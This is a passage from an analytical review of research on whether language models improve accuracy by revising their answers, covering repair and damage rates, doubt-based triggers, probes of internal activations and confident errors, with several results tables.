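| Model | Accuracy before → after | Repair rate | Damage rate | Repair ÷ damage | Ratio needed |
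|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 64.9% → 63.7% | 19.0% | 12.1% | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 71.0% → 78.1% | 44.9% | 8.3% | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3% → 84.0% | 33.8% | 4.4% | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% → 92.1% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 7.5 | 14.6 |
| Qwen-Max | 96.1% → 96.4% | 11.5% | 0.1% | over 75 | 24.6 |

GPT-4 Turbo has a better ratio of repair rate to damage rate than Llama3-8B, yet it loses accuracy while Llama3-8B gains seven points. If the two models swapped initial accuracies but kept their rates, GPT-4 Turbo would gain about 4.7 points and Llama3-8B would lose about 4.9. A strong model can avoid a loss if it almost never changes a right answer, as Qwen-Max does, but Qwen-Max gains only 0.3 points.

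Yang and colleagues propose a score for comparing models with different starting accuracies. It places the final accuracy on a scale from A² to 2A − A², where A is the starting accuracy. On GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo scores 38 and Llama3-8B scores 67. But the score is above 50 exactly when accuracy rises, so it still favours models with more errors to fix.

A trigger can raise accuracy even where always revising lowers it a lot. When GPT-4 Turbo revised every answer, its accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 85.0% to 77.4%, a much larger loss than on GSM8K. Yet the ratio a trigger would need is about 1.96 on both tasks. With the example's catch and false alarm rates, the trigger would gain 2.4 points on CommonSenseQA and only 0.5 on GSM8K, because CommonSenseQA has more errors to repair.

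Stronger models' errors may also be harder to repair. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2025) found that a weaker model repaired its own errors at 1.6 times the rate of a stronger one. In the table above, the repair rate also falls as accuracy rises from Llama3-8B to Qwen-Max, but GLM4-9B, the least accurate of the five, doesn't fit the pattern.

### How the prompt changes the calculation

The wording of the revision prompt changes both rates, usually in the same direction. Yang and colleagues tried three prompts on Llama3-8B: repeating the question, telling the model that its answer was likely to be correct, and asking "Are you sure?" with an instruction to reconsider. The table shows the results on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions, where the model's initial accuracy was 62.2%. The last three columns are calculated from the formula and give the change in percentage points.

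| Prompt | Repair rate | Damage rate | Always revise | Example trigger | Perfect trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question | 13.1% | 5.1% | +1.8 | +2.8 | +5.0 |
| Reassures the model | 2.0% | 1.0% | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Casts doubt on the answer | 26.0% | 28.9% | −8.1 | +3.3 | +9.8 |

The doubting prompt is the worst choice for always-revise but the best for a perfect trigger, which never revises a right answer. Even with the example trigger, it does slightly better than repeating the question. A developer who chooses a revision prompt by its always-revise score may therefore choose the wrong one for a triggered system. However, the calculation assumes that the doubting prompt is no more likely to spoil right answers that trigger revision than right answers that don't.

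### When doubtful answers behave differently

The worked example also assumes that the repair and damage rates are the same among answers that set off the trigger as among all answers. The net-gain formula is exact without this assumption if r and d are calculated from the triggered answers alone. But a developer who has only the overall rates has to assume that they also hold for the triggered answers.

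Right answers that the model doubts may be easier to overturn. Suppose revision damages 25% of the 160 right answers that set off the trigger and 6.25% of the 640 that don't. The overall damage rate is still 10%, and always-revise still loses 20 questions. But triggered revision now damages 40 right answers instead of 16, so its gain shrinks from 26 questions to 2. If revision damaged more than 26.25% of the triggered right answers, the trigger would lower accuracy.

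Wrong answers that the model doubts may also be easier to repair, which would increase the trigger's benefit. If the model repaired 40% of the triggered wrong answers and still damaged 25% of the triggered right ones, the gain would be 16.

Reitich found a less favourable pattern when he grouped 1,319 GSM8K questions by number of sentences. Llama 3.2 wrote two answers to each question and Qwen 2.5 chose between them, so a repair means the choice replaced a wrong first answer with a right one. Questions with six or more sentences had the lowest initial accuracy, 53.7%, so a trigger that fired on hard questions would have selected many of them. But this group also had the lowest repair rate, about 4%, and the highest damage rate, about 7.5%, so its accuracy fell while accuracy in the other groups rose. The evidence is weak because the group had only 134 questions and Reitich chose sentence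 count after comparing six features.

### Why an AUROC above 0.5 is not enough

Under a common assumption, any signal with an AUROC above 0.5 will raise accuracy at some threshold, but the gain can be too small to matter.

If the signal follows a bell curve for right answers and another of the same width for wrong answers, shifted towards more doubt, C / F rises without limit as the threshold becomes stricter. It eventually passes any break-even ratio, but by then the trigger may fire on almost no answers. Chen and colleagues give an example with an initial accuracy of 74%, a repair rate of 28% and a damage rate of 96%, where the break-even ratio is 9.76. In that example, a signal with an AUROC of 0.80 could raise accuracy by at most 0.26 percentage points.

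That damage rate is far higher than the rates Yang and colleagues measured on GSM8K, but the problem remains at more realistic rates. The next table shows the largest possible gain per 1,000 questions at the worked example's rates of 30% and 10%, under the bell-curve assumption.

| AUROC of the signal | Gain with 800 right at the start | Gain with 950 right at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
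| 0.60 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| 0.70 | 11.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.80 | 22.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 34.9 | 4.3 |
| 1.00 | 60.0 | 15.0 |

The example trigger corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.83, near the top of the range that Yona and colleagues found for factual questions.

Chen and colleagues require an accuracy gain of at least one percentage point and calculate the lowest AUROC that could achieve it, which they call the calibration floor. In the worked example, the floor is about 0.68 when 800 answers are right at the start and about 0.98 when 950 are. In some cases there is no floor, because even a perfect signal would raise accuracy by less than a point.

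These gains also require the best threshold, which a developer has to estimate from a limited number of labelled answers. When the possible gain is one or two questions in 1,000, a small error in the threshold can turn the gain into a loss.

### What happens over repeated rounds

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, worked out where accuracy ends up if a system revises every answer in every round. If the rates stay constant, each round keeps a share 1 − d of the right answers and repairs a share r of the wrong ones:

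Aₜ = (1 − d)Aₜ₋₁ + r(1 − Aₜ₋₁)

Accuracy stops changing when the repairs equal the damage, which happens at L = r / (r + d). Each round multiplies the remaining distance to this limit by 1 − r − d, so after t rounds:

Aₜ = L + (1 − r − d)ᵗ(A₀ − L)

In the worked example, the limit is 75% and each round removes 40% of the distance to it. Accuracy therefore falls from 80% to 78%, 76.8% and then 76.1%. A model that started at 40% with the same rates would rise to 54%, then 62.4%, and also approach 75%. This limit is the same as the threshold below which revising every answer raises accuracy. Accuracy that starts above the limit falls towards it, although Yang and colleagues call the limit an upper bound. This happened in one of their tests, with Llama3-8B on GSM8K and the prompt "Are you sure?".

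To test the formula, Yang and colleagues measured the rates in a single round, used them to predict accuracy in the next rounds, and compared the predictions with five actual rounds. The predicted and measured curves lie close together in their graphs. They also chose Llama3-8B's initial answers to set its starting accuracy at different values between 0% and 100%, and its final accuracy was about the same each time. But the paper doesn't quantify the prediction errors, and it covers only some of the 64 possible pairs of its eight models and eight datasets.

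The theory's weak point is its assumption that rates stay constant from round to round. Suppose that each revision has a 60% chance of repairing 100 of the 200 wrong answers and no chance of repairing the other 100. The first round repairs 60 answers, or 30%. The second repairs 24 of the remaining 140, or 17%, so a formula that assumes a constant 30% would predict too much improvement. Yang and colleagues found that Llama3-8B's rates hardly changed between rounds. However, *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, which tested repeated code repair with GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found that recovery depended overwhelmingly on the task.

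Using a trigger in every round raises the limit on accuracy. The effective repair rate becomes Cr, or 21% in the example, and the effective damage rate becomes Fd, or 2%, so accuracy would approach 91.3%. This requires the trigger to have the same chance of catching each error in every round. If it fires on the same 300 questions each time, the 60 errors it missed at first are never corrected, and accuracy approaches 75% among the 300 and only 86.5% overall.

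### A rule for when to stop

*Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026) turns the calculation for always-revise into a rule that a system should revise again only if r / d is greater than A / (1 − A). In the worked example, r / d is 3 and A / (1 − A) is 4, so the system shouldn't revise even once.

The rule is more useful for deciding whether to start revising than when to stop. If the rates are constant and the model begins below its limit, accuracy approaches the limit without passing it, so the rule always permits another round. The gains shrink, but the rule doesn't account for the computation each round takes. It can stop revision only if the rates get worse or the developer measures them again as revision goes on.

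Liu and Meng tested repeated revision on GSM8K, MATH and StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning. o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level. GPT-5 and four other models lost accuracy. The models that avoided a loss all had damage rates below 0.5%.

The formula would predict that boundary for strong models, but the boundary varies with accuracy and repair rate. At 95% accuracy and a repair rate of 10%, the highest damage rate that doesn't lower accuracy is about 0.5%. At 80% accuracy and a repair rate of 30%, it is 7.5%.

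They also changed the prompt so that GPT-4o-mini had to verify its answer before revising it. The damage rate fell from 2% to 0%, and the change in accuracy went from a loss of 6.2 points to a gain of 0.2. A damage rate of 2% can't lower accuracy by more than two points in one round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. The new prompt prevented harm but barely improved accuracy, because improvement depends on the repair rate.

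Another of their experiments used the model's confidence to decide when to stop. This ended the harmful rounds, but asking the model for its confidence lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. The net-gain formula leaves out any such loss, since it is based on the assumption that measuring doubt doesn't affect the answers.

### Do measured rates hold on new questions?

To use any of these formulas in advance, a developer has to measure the rates on questions with known answers and assume they hold on new ones. Reitich tested this assumption with generated arithmetic problems at five levels of depth, where deeper problems nest more operations. A model solved each problem alone, then again with a worked solution in view, usually from another model.

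Reitich measured the rates on two sets of problems and predicted accuracy at each level on a third. When Llama 3.2 was given its own worked solutions, the predictions were off by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points on average. When the solutions came from another model, the average error was 2.7 to 5.1 points, and the largest error was about 14 points.

The mix of questions mattered more. For Mistral with Llama 3.2's solutions, one overall pair of rates predicted accuracy with an average error of 0.8 points when the new problems had the same mix of difficulty levels. When all the new problems came from one level, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level cut it to about 3.8 points. A developer who measures the rates on easy questions and deploys the system on hard ones could therefore misjudge whether revision raises accuracy.

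A prediction can be useful without being precise. When Llama 3.2 received Mistral's solutions, the rates predicted a loss at every level. Following that prediction kept accuracy at 84.9%, while using the solutions every time would have lowered it to 64.9%.

Repair and damage rates also depend on what the model is shown. On one set of 500 problems, Llama 3.2 repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers and damaged 114 of its 419 right ones after being shown Mistral's solutions. When Mistral was shown Llama 3.2's solutions, it repaired 263 of 327 wrong answers and damaged 10 of 173 right ones. In a programming test, Llama 3.2 broke 28 of the 357 passing programs it revised. It broke 100 when a helper text from Mistral was added to the same prompt.

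Rates measured for separate steps may not predict their combined accuracy well either. Reitich had Qwen 2.5 check Mistral's answer after its second attempt, with the option to replace it, and predicted the final accuracy from the rates of the two steps. When each step used the same pair of rates for all problems, the prediction was off by 12.1 points on pairs of linear equations and by 10.7 on the deepest arithmetic problems. Using separate rates for each type of problem reduced the largest error to 6.2 points.

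## Can a model's doubt show which errors it is able to repair?

A model that doubts a wrong answer still has to produce a better one, and in a long solution it may also have to find the step where the mistake happened. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it might be able to solve a problem on a second attempt even though its first attempt showed no sign of doubt.

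### Finding mistakes and fixing them

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding mistakes and fixing them separately. They used 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of task, including sorting words alphabetically and multi-step arithmetic. Human annotators marked the first logical mistake in each solution for four of the tasks, and a program marked most of the solutions for the fifth. The annotators had no special expertise but agreed almost perfectly, so the mistakes were not subtle.

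Five models then had to give the number of the first wrong step or reply that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% accuracy overall when it judged each step with a plain yes or no. When it reasoned about each step before judging it, it reached 90.7% on tracking shuffled objects but only 10.3% on logical deduction.

The models also had trouble noticing that anything was wrong. Tyen and colleagues used the same replies to predict whether each final answer was wrong, and scored the predictions with F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms. About 85% of the answers were wrong, so calling every answer wrong would have scored 78. Only 20 of the 60 combinations of model, task and prompt beat that. More thorough checking led the models to report mistakes more often in solutions that had none, perhaps because each extra check gave them another chance to do so.

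In the other half of the experiment, the researchers gave a model the true location of the mistake and had it backtrack. Performance rose on all five tasks, with little effect on answers that were already right. They concluded that self-correction fails because models can't find their mistakes, not because they can't fix them. However, the model also learned from the location that there was a mistake, so this experiment can't show whether knowing that alone would have been enough to improve its answers.

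Some later models still struggled to locate errors. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) asked models to find the first wrong step in students' math solutions, and they struggled even when shown a correct solution. The strongest recent models do better. Before using Claude Opus 5.5 to locate errors, Theron tested it on 200 solutions from an existing benchmark. The model found the exact step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions and reported no error in 97 of 100 correct ones. But it had a reference solution and was checking other models' work, so this doesn't show that a model can find its own mistakes while answering.

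### Answering, checking and answering again

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, studied factual questions, where there is no chain of reasoning to search for a mistake. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, went through 7,227 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset in three stages:

1. It gave a short answer without reasoning and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
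2. It saw the question and its answer again and replied Y or N to whether the answer was correct.
3. It saw the question, its answer and its verdict, and gave what it now believed to be the correct answer.

Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, a gain of about 267 questions. Kumaran and colleagues argue that random sampling can't explain the gain, because the model always picked its most probable token. But the first prompt forbade reasoning, while the second answers often contained some. By the standard of Kamoi and colleagues, this isn't a fair test of self-correction, since allowing reasoning in the first answer might have produced some of the same gain.

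The model endorsed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Using its verdicts to trigger revision would have given a false alarm rate of about 2% and a catch rate of about 31%.

The model's verdict on a wrong answer strongly affected whether it changed the answer, but made little difference to whether the new answer was right. It changed 528 of the 540 wrong answers it had rejected, but only about 27% of those it had endorsed. About a third of the changes in each group produced a right answer.

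This makes the verdict a poor trigger for revision here. If a third of the 528 changes succeeded, revising only the rejected answers would have repaired about 176, a gain of at most 2.4 percentage points. Revising everything gained 3.7 points, because the model repaired some wrong answers it had accepted and made very few right answers wrong.

### Which changes succeed?

Kumaran and colleagues compared the model's overt signals with a probe of its internal activations. The table shows AUROCs only for wrong initial answers. The strength of the verdict is the difference between the log-probabilities of Y and N.

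| Outcome to predict | Wrong answers | Answer probability | Stated confidence | Strength of verdict | Overt signals combined | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model rejects the answer | 1,764 | 0.530 | 0.703 | not used | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| The model changes the answer | 1,764 | 0.508 | 0.657 | 0.907 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| The second answer is right | 1,764 | 0.526 | 0.567 | 0.740 | 0.724 | 0.751 |
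| The second answer is right, among changed answers | 856 | 0.518 | 0.524 | 0.531 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The last two rows show what overt doubt can and can't predict. Across all wrong answers, the strength of the verdict predicts repair fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.740. But this is mostly because the verdict predicts whether the model will change an answer, and a wrong answer can't become right unless the model changes it. Among the 856 answers that the model did change, no overt signal predicted repair much better than guessing. The combined score of 0.475 is slightly below chance, which can happen when a classifier trained on uninformative signals is tested on new cases.

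The probe used activations at the line break directly after the answer. The model processes text from left to right, so these activations can reflect the question and the answer but not the later request to check it. The researchers trained a logistic regression on four fifths of the data and used it to score the remaining fifth. They did this five times, holding out a different fifth each time, so that every answer was scored by a classifier that had not been trained on it.

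An AUROC of 0.614 is modest. If a third of changes succeed overall, then under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, about 41% would succeed in the higher-scoring half and 26% in the lower-scoring half. Skipping the lower-scoring half would save computation but lose about 39% of the repairs. Skipping the failed repairs in that half wouldn't raise accuracy, because those answers are wrong either way.

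Some of the 0.614 may also reflect something other than knowledge of a better answer. With 856 cases, the margin of error is about ±0.04. A classifier that used only word frequencies and text lengths reached 0.585 when predicting whether second answers were correct, although it's unclear from the paper whether this result comes from the same 856 cases. In a further test, these text features added nothing to the overt signals.

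The researchers also checked whether the probe only measured the model's knowledge of the topic. They estimated that knowledge by asking the model each question 20 times and taking the share of right answers. Adding the probe to this estimate and the overt signals raised the AUROC for predicting a correct second answer from 0.915 to 0.934. But scores this high must come from a wider set of answers than the 856 changed ones, so the test doesn't show whether the probe detects repairable errors.

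### An evaluation stored after the answer

The choice of the line break came from an earlier study by Kumaran and other colleagues, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*. It tested whether a model computes its confidence only when asked for it or already has an estimate by the end of its answer. The researchers took activations at the line break from a low-confidence answer and inserted them while the model was rating a high-confidence one. This lowered the model's stated confidence. The reverse swap raised it, while swaps between answers with similar confidence did not consistently shift it in either direction. This suggests that the model had evaluated its answer before it reached the request for a rating.

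In the later study, Kumaran and colleagues used *activation patching* to test whether the same position affects error detection. They first replaced the representations of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which removed the information about which answer the model had given. They measured error detection with d′, which is zero when Y and N replies don't separate right answers from wrong ones. The replacement reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original activation at the line break in one layer, leaving the rest of the damage in place. This raised d′ to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss.

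Restoring the token after the line break had no effect, although a probe could predict the verdict from that token too. A probe can therefore find information that the model doesn't use at that position. Replacing the line break's activation with an average also had no effect by itself, probably because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information.

The patching test supports a causal role for the activation in noticing errors, but the researchers didn't measure whether changing the activation made second answers more accurate. The claim that the model has an internal signal of which errors it can fix therefore rests on the probes alone.

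### How well the result replicates

The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model, and with MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They also gave Gemma wrong answers written by GPT-4o instead of its own. The table shows AUROCs for predicting whether a changed answer was right.

| Test | Changed wrong answers | Overt signals combined | Probe |
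|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, own answers, TriviaQA | 856 | 0.475 | 0.614 |
| Qwen, own answers, TriviaQA | 741 | 0.575 | 0.679 |
| Gemma, own answers, MNLI | 663 | 0.512 | 0.862 |
| Gemma, plausible wrong answers from GPT-4o | 1,444 | 0.637 | 0.859 |
| Gemma, clearly wrong answers from GPT-4o | 1,791 | 0.694 | 0.822 |
| Gemma, unrelated answers from GPT-4o | 1,915 | 0.706 | 0.813 |

The probe outperformed the overt signals every time. Qwen's result is the closest comparison, and it is still modest. The paper's main text gives 0.774 for Qwen, but that figure includes wrong answers the model didn't change. Repair is easier on MNLI because a model that rejects one of the three labels has only two left. When Gemma had correctly rejected an answer there, 89.6% of its changes succeeded.

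In the tests with GPT-4o's answers, which do not measure self-correction, Gemma had already answered most of the questions correctly by itself, and 83% to 89% of its changes succeeded. Predicting success in these tests therefore largely means predicting whether Gemma can answer the question correctly. The overt signals also did better than chance here.

A probe trained to predict successful changes on one task was of little use on the other. The TriviaQA probe scored 0.547 on MNLI, and the MNLI probe scored 0.477 on TriviaQA. By contrast, a probe trained on MNLI to predict the model's verdict scored 0.934 on TriviaQA. A developer who wanted to predict repairs would probably have to collect and label revised answers for each new task.

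### Do models act on their doubt?

A developer could let the model decide whether to revise instead of using a trigger. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confidence affects a simpler decision, whether to answer at all. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each and got 637 right. It then received the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

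GPT-4o abstained on 566 questions, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones far better than question difficulty did. Accuracy among the questions it answered rose from 63.7% to 69.1%. Abstaining cut wrong answers from 363 to 134, but it also left far fewer right answers, 300 instead of 637.

To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers changed confidence inside Gemma 3 27B. They subtracted the model's average activations on 25 low-confidence questions from its average activations on 25 high-confidence questions. Adding this difference to the activations on new questions made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more. The abstention rate was 28.2% without intervention, 7.0% with the strongest push towards confidence, and 66.5% with the strongest push towards doubt.

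This is good evidence that something related to confidence drives abstention. But the researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so the intervention may have acted partly on the model's preference for abstaining. They attributed 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence and 26% to changes in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

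Abstaining also demands less than revising, because the model doesn't have to produce a better answer. Theron's experiment with inserted confidence percentages tested revision directly. It used only problems that a model had solved in some attempts and failed in others, so the model was capable of solving them. In one version, the prompt included an instruction to re-examine earlier steps whenever the model's rating for the solution so far was below 50%.

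The table shows what happened when the model continued from its first wrong step under this instruction. The last column shows the results when a plain sentence saying that the step contained an error replaced the inserted percentage.

| Model | Reconsidered after 10% | Solved after 95% | Solved after 10% | Solved after the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.7% | 23.0% | 38.0% | 39.1% |
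| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.3% | 16.6% | 32.5% | 33.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 29.5% | 6.9% | 9.4% | 14.2% |
| Phi-4 | 83.5% | 3.5% | 38.5% | 42.5% |

Low confidence made the models reconsider more often and solve more problems, but no model solved more than 38.5% of them after an inserted percentage. Llama reconsidered in 92.3% of its continuations but reached the right answer in about a third. Even when a model reconsiders at the right place, it often fails to repair the mistake. These results are less favourable than those of Tyen and colleagues, though the tasks, models and backtracking methods all differed.

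The inserted doubt also triggered reconsideration almost as often when the step was correct. Llama reconsidered in 91.7% of those continuations, and its share of right answers fell by the 22.8 points mentioned earlier. By Theron's calculation, at least 59% of the steps flagged for Llama would have to be wrong for the intervention to raise accuracy. The break-even share was 81% for Mistral and 28% for Qwen.

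Showing a model its measured uncertainty can also do harm. *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (Grace and Wang, 2026) studied four open-weight models that answer questions about recordings. The probability of the first token ranked errors reasonably well, with a mean AUROC of 0.740 on multiple-choice questions. The researchers then gave the models the question, their previous answer and an uncertainty score, and asked them to revise. To explain the score, some prompts also included a summary of how it related to accuracy or thirty worked examples.

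Accuracy fell by 10.4 to 12.3 percentage points, and by as much as 23.6 points when the models had to reason before revising. Grace and Wang conclude that the models don't reliably use their own uncertainty to correct themselves. However, they don't report what happens when models revise without seeing a score, so the request to revise may have caused some or all of the loss. The result also doesn't rule out using the same score in ordinary code to trigger revision, without showing it to the model.

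### Confident errors

A trigger can't catch a wrong answer when its doubt signal is low. These *confident errors* limit the share of wrong answers it catches, however good the model is at repair.

Whether an error counts as confident depends on the signal used to measure confidence. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that Apple runs on its devices. The model's stated confidence averaged about 99%, with AUROCs of only 0.529 on trivia and 0.519 on mathematics. Agreement among five samples was the only signal tested that robustly separated right from wrong answers on both tasks.

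In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters gave the wrong option, D, with a token entropy of zero, but five samples produced D, A, B, D and C. A trigger based on token entropy would miss this error, while one based on disagreement among samples would catch it. However, the two measurements can't come from the same probability distribution, because a token with nearly all the probability would be sampled almost every time. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the sampling settings.

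Sampling fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. If it misreads a problem in the first sentence and then solves the misread problem correctly, ten samples may all give the same wrong answer. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, call this *committed failure* and contrast it with *persistent uncertainty*, where doubt builds throughout the solution. They argue that a committed failure can still leave a trace of doubt in the early tokens, before the model settles on a path.

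They looked for that trace by training classifiers to predict wrong answers from token probabilities in the first 128 to 2,048 tokens, and compared these classifiers with ones that used the whole solution. In 14 of 23 combinations of model and dataset, an early part of the solution predicted failure better than the whole. They labelled these combinations "committed failure" and the other nine "persistent uncertainty".

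The evidence for the distinction is weaker than those counts suggest. The average advantage of the early tokens was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers report that all 14 committed combinations showed this advantage, but they had used it to classify the combinations. They also tested agreement among samples on only three models, with 15 samples per question. Agreement predicted failure much better than token probabilities in all three, including the one classified as committed (about 0.78 against 0.42). Combining the two signals gave small gains of 0.026 to 0.045, and the smallest was for the committed model, which should benefit most according to the theory.

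Missing information is another source of stable errors. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested questions that depend on a special meaning of a word, without giving the model the definition. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, disagreement among ten samples, entropy and stated confidence all had AUROCs of about 0.62. When the questions gave a common word a new meaning, the AUROCs fell to between 0.46 and 0.56. A model that applies the usual meaning can give the same wrong answer consistently and with high confidence. Asking it to reconsider wouldn't supply the definition, so these errors are hard to catch and to repair without outside information.

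A model can also write a wrong program without showing marked uncertainty in any part of it. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) examined the least confident 10% of tokens in each program, since an average over the whole program could hide local uncertainty. The scores for right and wrong programs still overlapped heavily. On one benchmark, two models were more confident in these tokens when the program was wrong. However, *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that in step-by-step reasoning, uncertainty, measured by entropy, was higher on average in faulty segments than in sound ones.

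A second model can expose some errors that the first model's own signals miss. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) looked at the 5% of answers for which a model's own samples showed the least uncertainty. Within this group, disagreement with other models was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

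## Does revising only the doubtful answers beat the fixed policies?

A trigger that misses many errors can still be useful if it does better than both never revising and always revising. Zhang compared the three policies using 29 open-weight models of up to 123 billion parameters on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause (deciding whether statements about correlations support a causal claim). Some model-task pairs are missing, which leaves 82 settings.

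Always revising lowered accuracy in 20 of the 28 BoolQ settings, 10 of the 28 GSM8K settings and 9 of the 26 Corr2Cause settings. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same initial answers, ranging from strong pressure to keep the answer to strong pressure to change it. All five lowered accuracy on average, so one badly worded prompt can't explain the losses on BoolQ. A neutral request to double-check lowered it least. Under stronger pressure to change answers, models corrected more wrong answers, but the number of correct answers they made wrong rose by even more.

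### A trigger trained on past revisions

Zhang's trigger is a small classifier rather than a hand-picked threshold on one doubt signal. Its inputs are many measurements of the initial answer, including the probabilities of the possible answers, the length of the response and whether the final answer is in the expected format. Zhang trained it on questions with known answers to predict whether revision would help or harm. The classifier runs before any revision is generated, so the system doesn't generate revisions it won't use.

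The table compares the trigger with whichever fixed policy scored higher in the same setting. The counts come from Zhang's published accuracies, and four settings have no trigger result.

| Task | Settings | Trigger beats both policies | Ties with the better one | Falls below the better one | Beats both by a point or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 25 | 19 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| GSM8K | 28 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
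| Corr2Cause | 25 | 5 | 7 | 13 | 2 |
| All | 78 | 29 | 16 | 33 | 9 |

The trigger usually beat the fixed policies on BoolQ but usually didn't on the other two tasks. Most of the wins were small. The median winning margin on BoolQ was 0.9 points, and four of the five wins on GSM8K were by a single question out of 1,319.

The better fixed policy is a demanding but fair standard, because a developer needs labelled answers to train the trigger and could use the same answers to find which fixed policy works better. Zhang also had a program choose one of the three policies for each setting. It chose a fixed policy in 17 of the 28 GSM8K settings and 11 of the 26 Corr2Cause settings. In 10 of the 82 settings, the chosen policy scored lower than never revising.

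The trigger also saved computation. Compared with always revising, it used a median of 57% fewer revision tokens on BoolQ, but only 8% fewer on GSM8K and 3% fewer on Corr2Cause.

### The best and worst results

The largest win for a trigger in the study was with Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ. The model scored 86.0% with the trigger, compared with 80.8% without revision and 72.3% when it revised every answer. The triggered revisions corrected 276 wrong answers but made 106 correct answers wrong, so a more selective trigger could have gained more.

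Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause is the opposite case. Always revising raised its accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the trigger it stayed at 56.1%, 27.6 points lower than with always revising. The trigger probably fired on few answers or none. Comparing the trigger only with never revising would not have shown this loss.

That gain may not reflect better reasoning, however. Three other models scored exactly 84.77% on Corr2Cause before revision, and a fourth did after revision. No score under any policy was more than half a point higher. Probably 84.77% of the questions have the same answer, likely "no", and these models gave it every time. If so, a program that always answered "no" would beat the revised Qwen3-Coder-30B. The revision prompt's instruction to correct an answer if the statements didn't justify it could easily push a model towards "no".

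It is also unclear how much of the trigger's success comes from detecting doubt. Zhang tested simpler triggers that used a threshold on one kind of measurement. On BoolQ, triggers based on confidence beat both fixed policies in 10 of 17 runs, and triggers based on the answer's format did so in 15 of 23. On Corr2Cause, the counts were 1 of 15 and 5 of 19, respectively. The runs cover different models, so they don't show that format is the better signal. But some of the benefit may come from giving the model another chance when its first answer was malformed.

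### How reliable are Zhang's results?

Zhang calls the trigger results exploratory because it is uncertain how the triggers were chosen. The latest version of the training program picks the classifier and threshold using training questions, then tests them on a separate set. Earlier versions searched for the threshold on the validation questions, and Zhang couldn't match every published result to a version. A threshold tuned on the test questions will look better than it is, which could explain many of the smaller wins. Such tuning is unlikely to explain a five-point gain on 3,270 questions, but training the classifier on some of the test questions could.

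The records are also inconsistent in three settings, where they list the trigger as revising every answer but report a different accuracy for it than for always revising.

Zhang's GSM8K results have a more basic problem, because many of the initial scores are implausibly low. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17.4%, Qwen2.5-7B at 21.7%, and even the much larger Qwen2.5-72B at only 40.9%. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 79.7% and 86.8% for the two smaller models on 1,000 GSM8K questions.

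The set-up is almost certainly responsible. Zhang documents the settings of only two GSM8K runs. The run with OLMo-3-7B, which started at 40.4%, allowed 256 tokens per answer and sent the question as plain text, without the usual formatting for chat models. The other run, with Phi-4-reasoning-plus, allowed 1,024 tokens of reasoning and started at 92.5%, although 650 of its 1,319 initial solutions ran out of tokens before finishing.

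If the Llama run used settings like OLMo's, many of its initial answers were probably incomplete or unreadable, and revision gave the model a second chance to finish. The rise in its score from 17.4% to 43.0% when it revised every answer would then be weak evidence that it can correct its reasoning. Revising only the doubtful answers raised the score slightly further, to 43.6%. Compared with always revising, this kept 20 correct answers from becoming wrong but left 12 wrong answers uncorrected, a net gain of eight questions.

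In the OLMo run, revision changed none of the 1,301 readable answers, so all three policies had the same score. The prompt told the model to keep its answer unless it could name a specific error, and the system treated unclear replies as decisions to keep the answer.

### Asking uncertain questions again

Sun reports a much larger gain. In the Reinforcement Inference experiment, DeepSeek-v3.2 answered MMLU-Pro exam questions and got a second pass when its first answer looked uncertain. Sun also gave every question a second pass, which lets us compare the trigger with both fixed policies.

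| Policy | Second passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask again | 0 | 60.72% |
| Ask again when uncertain | 7,347 | 84.03% |
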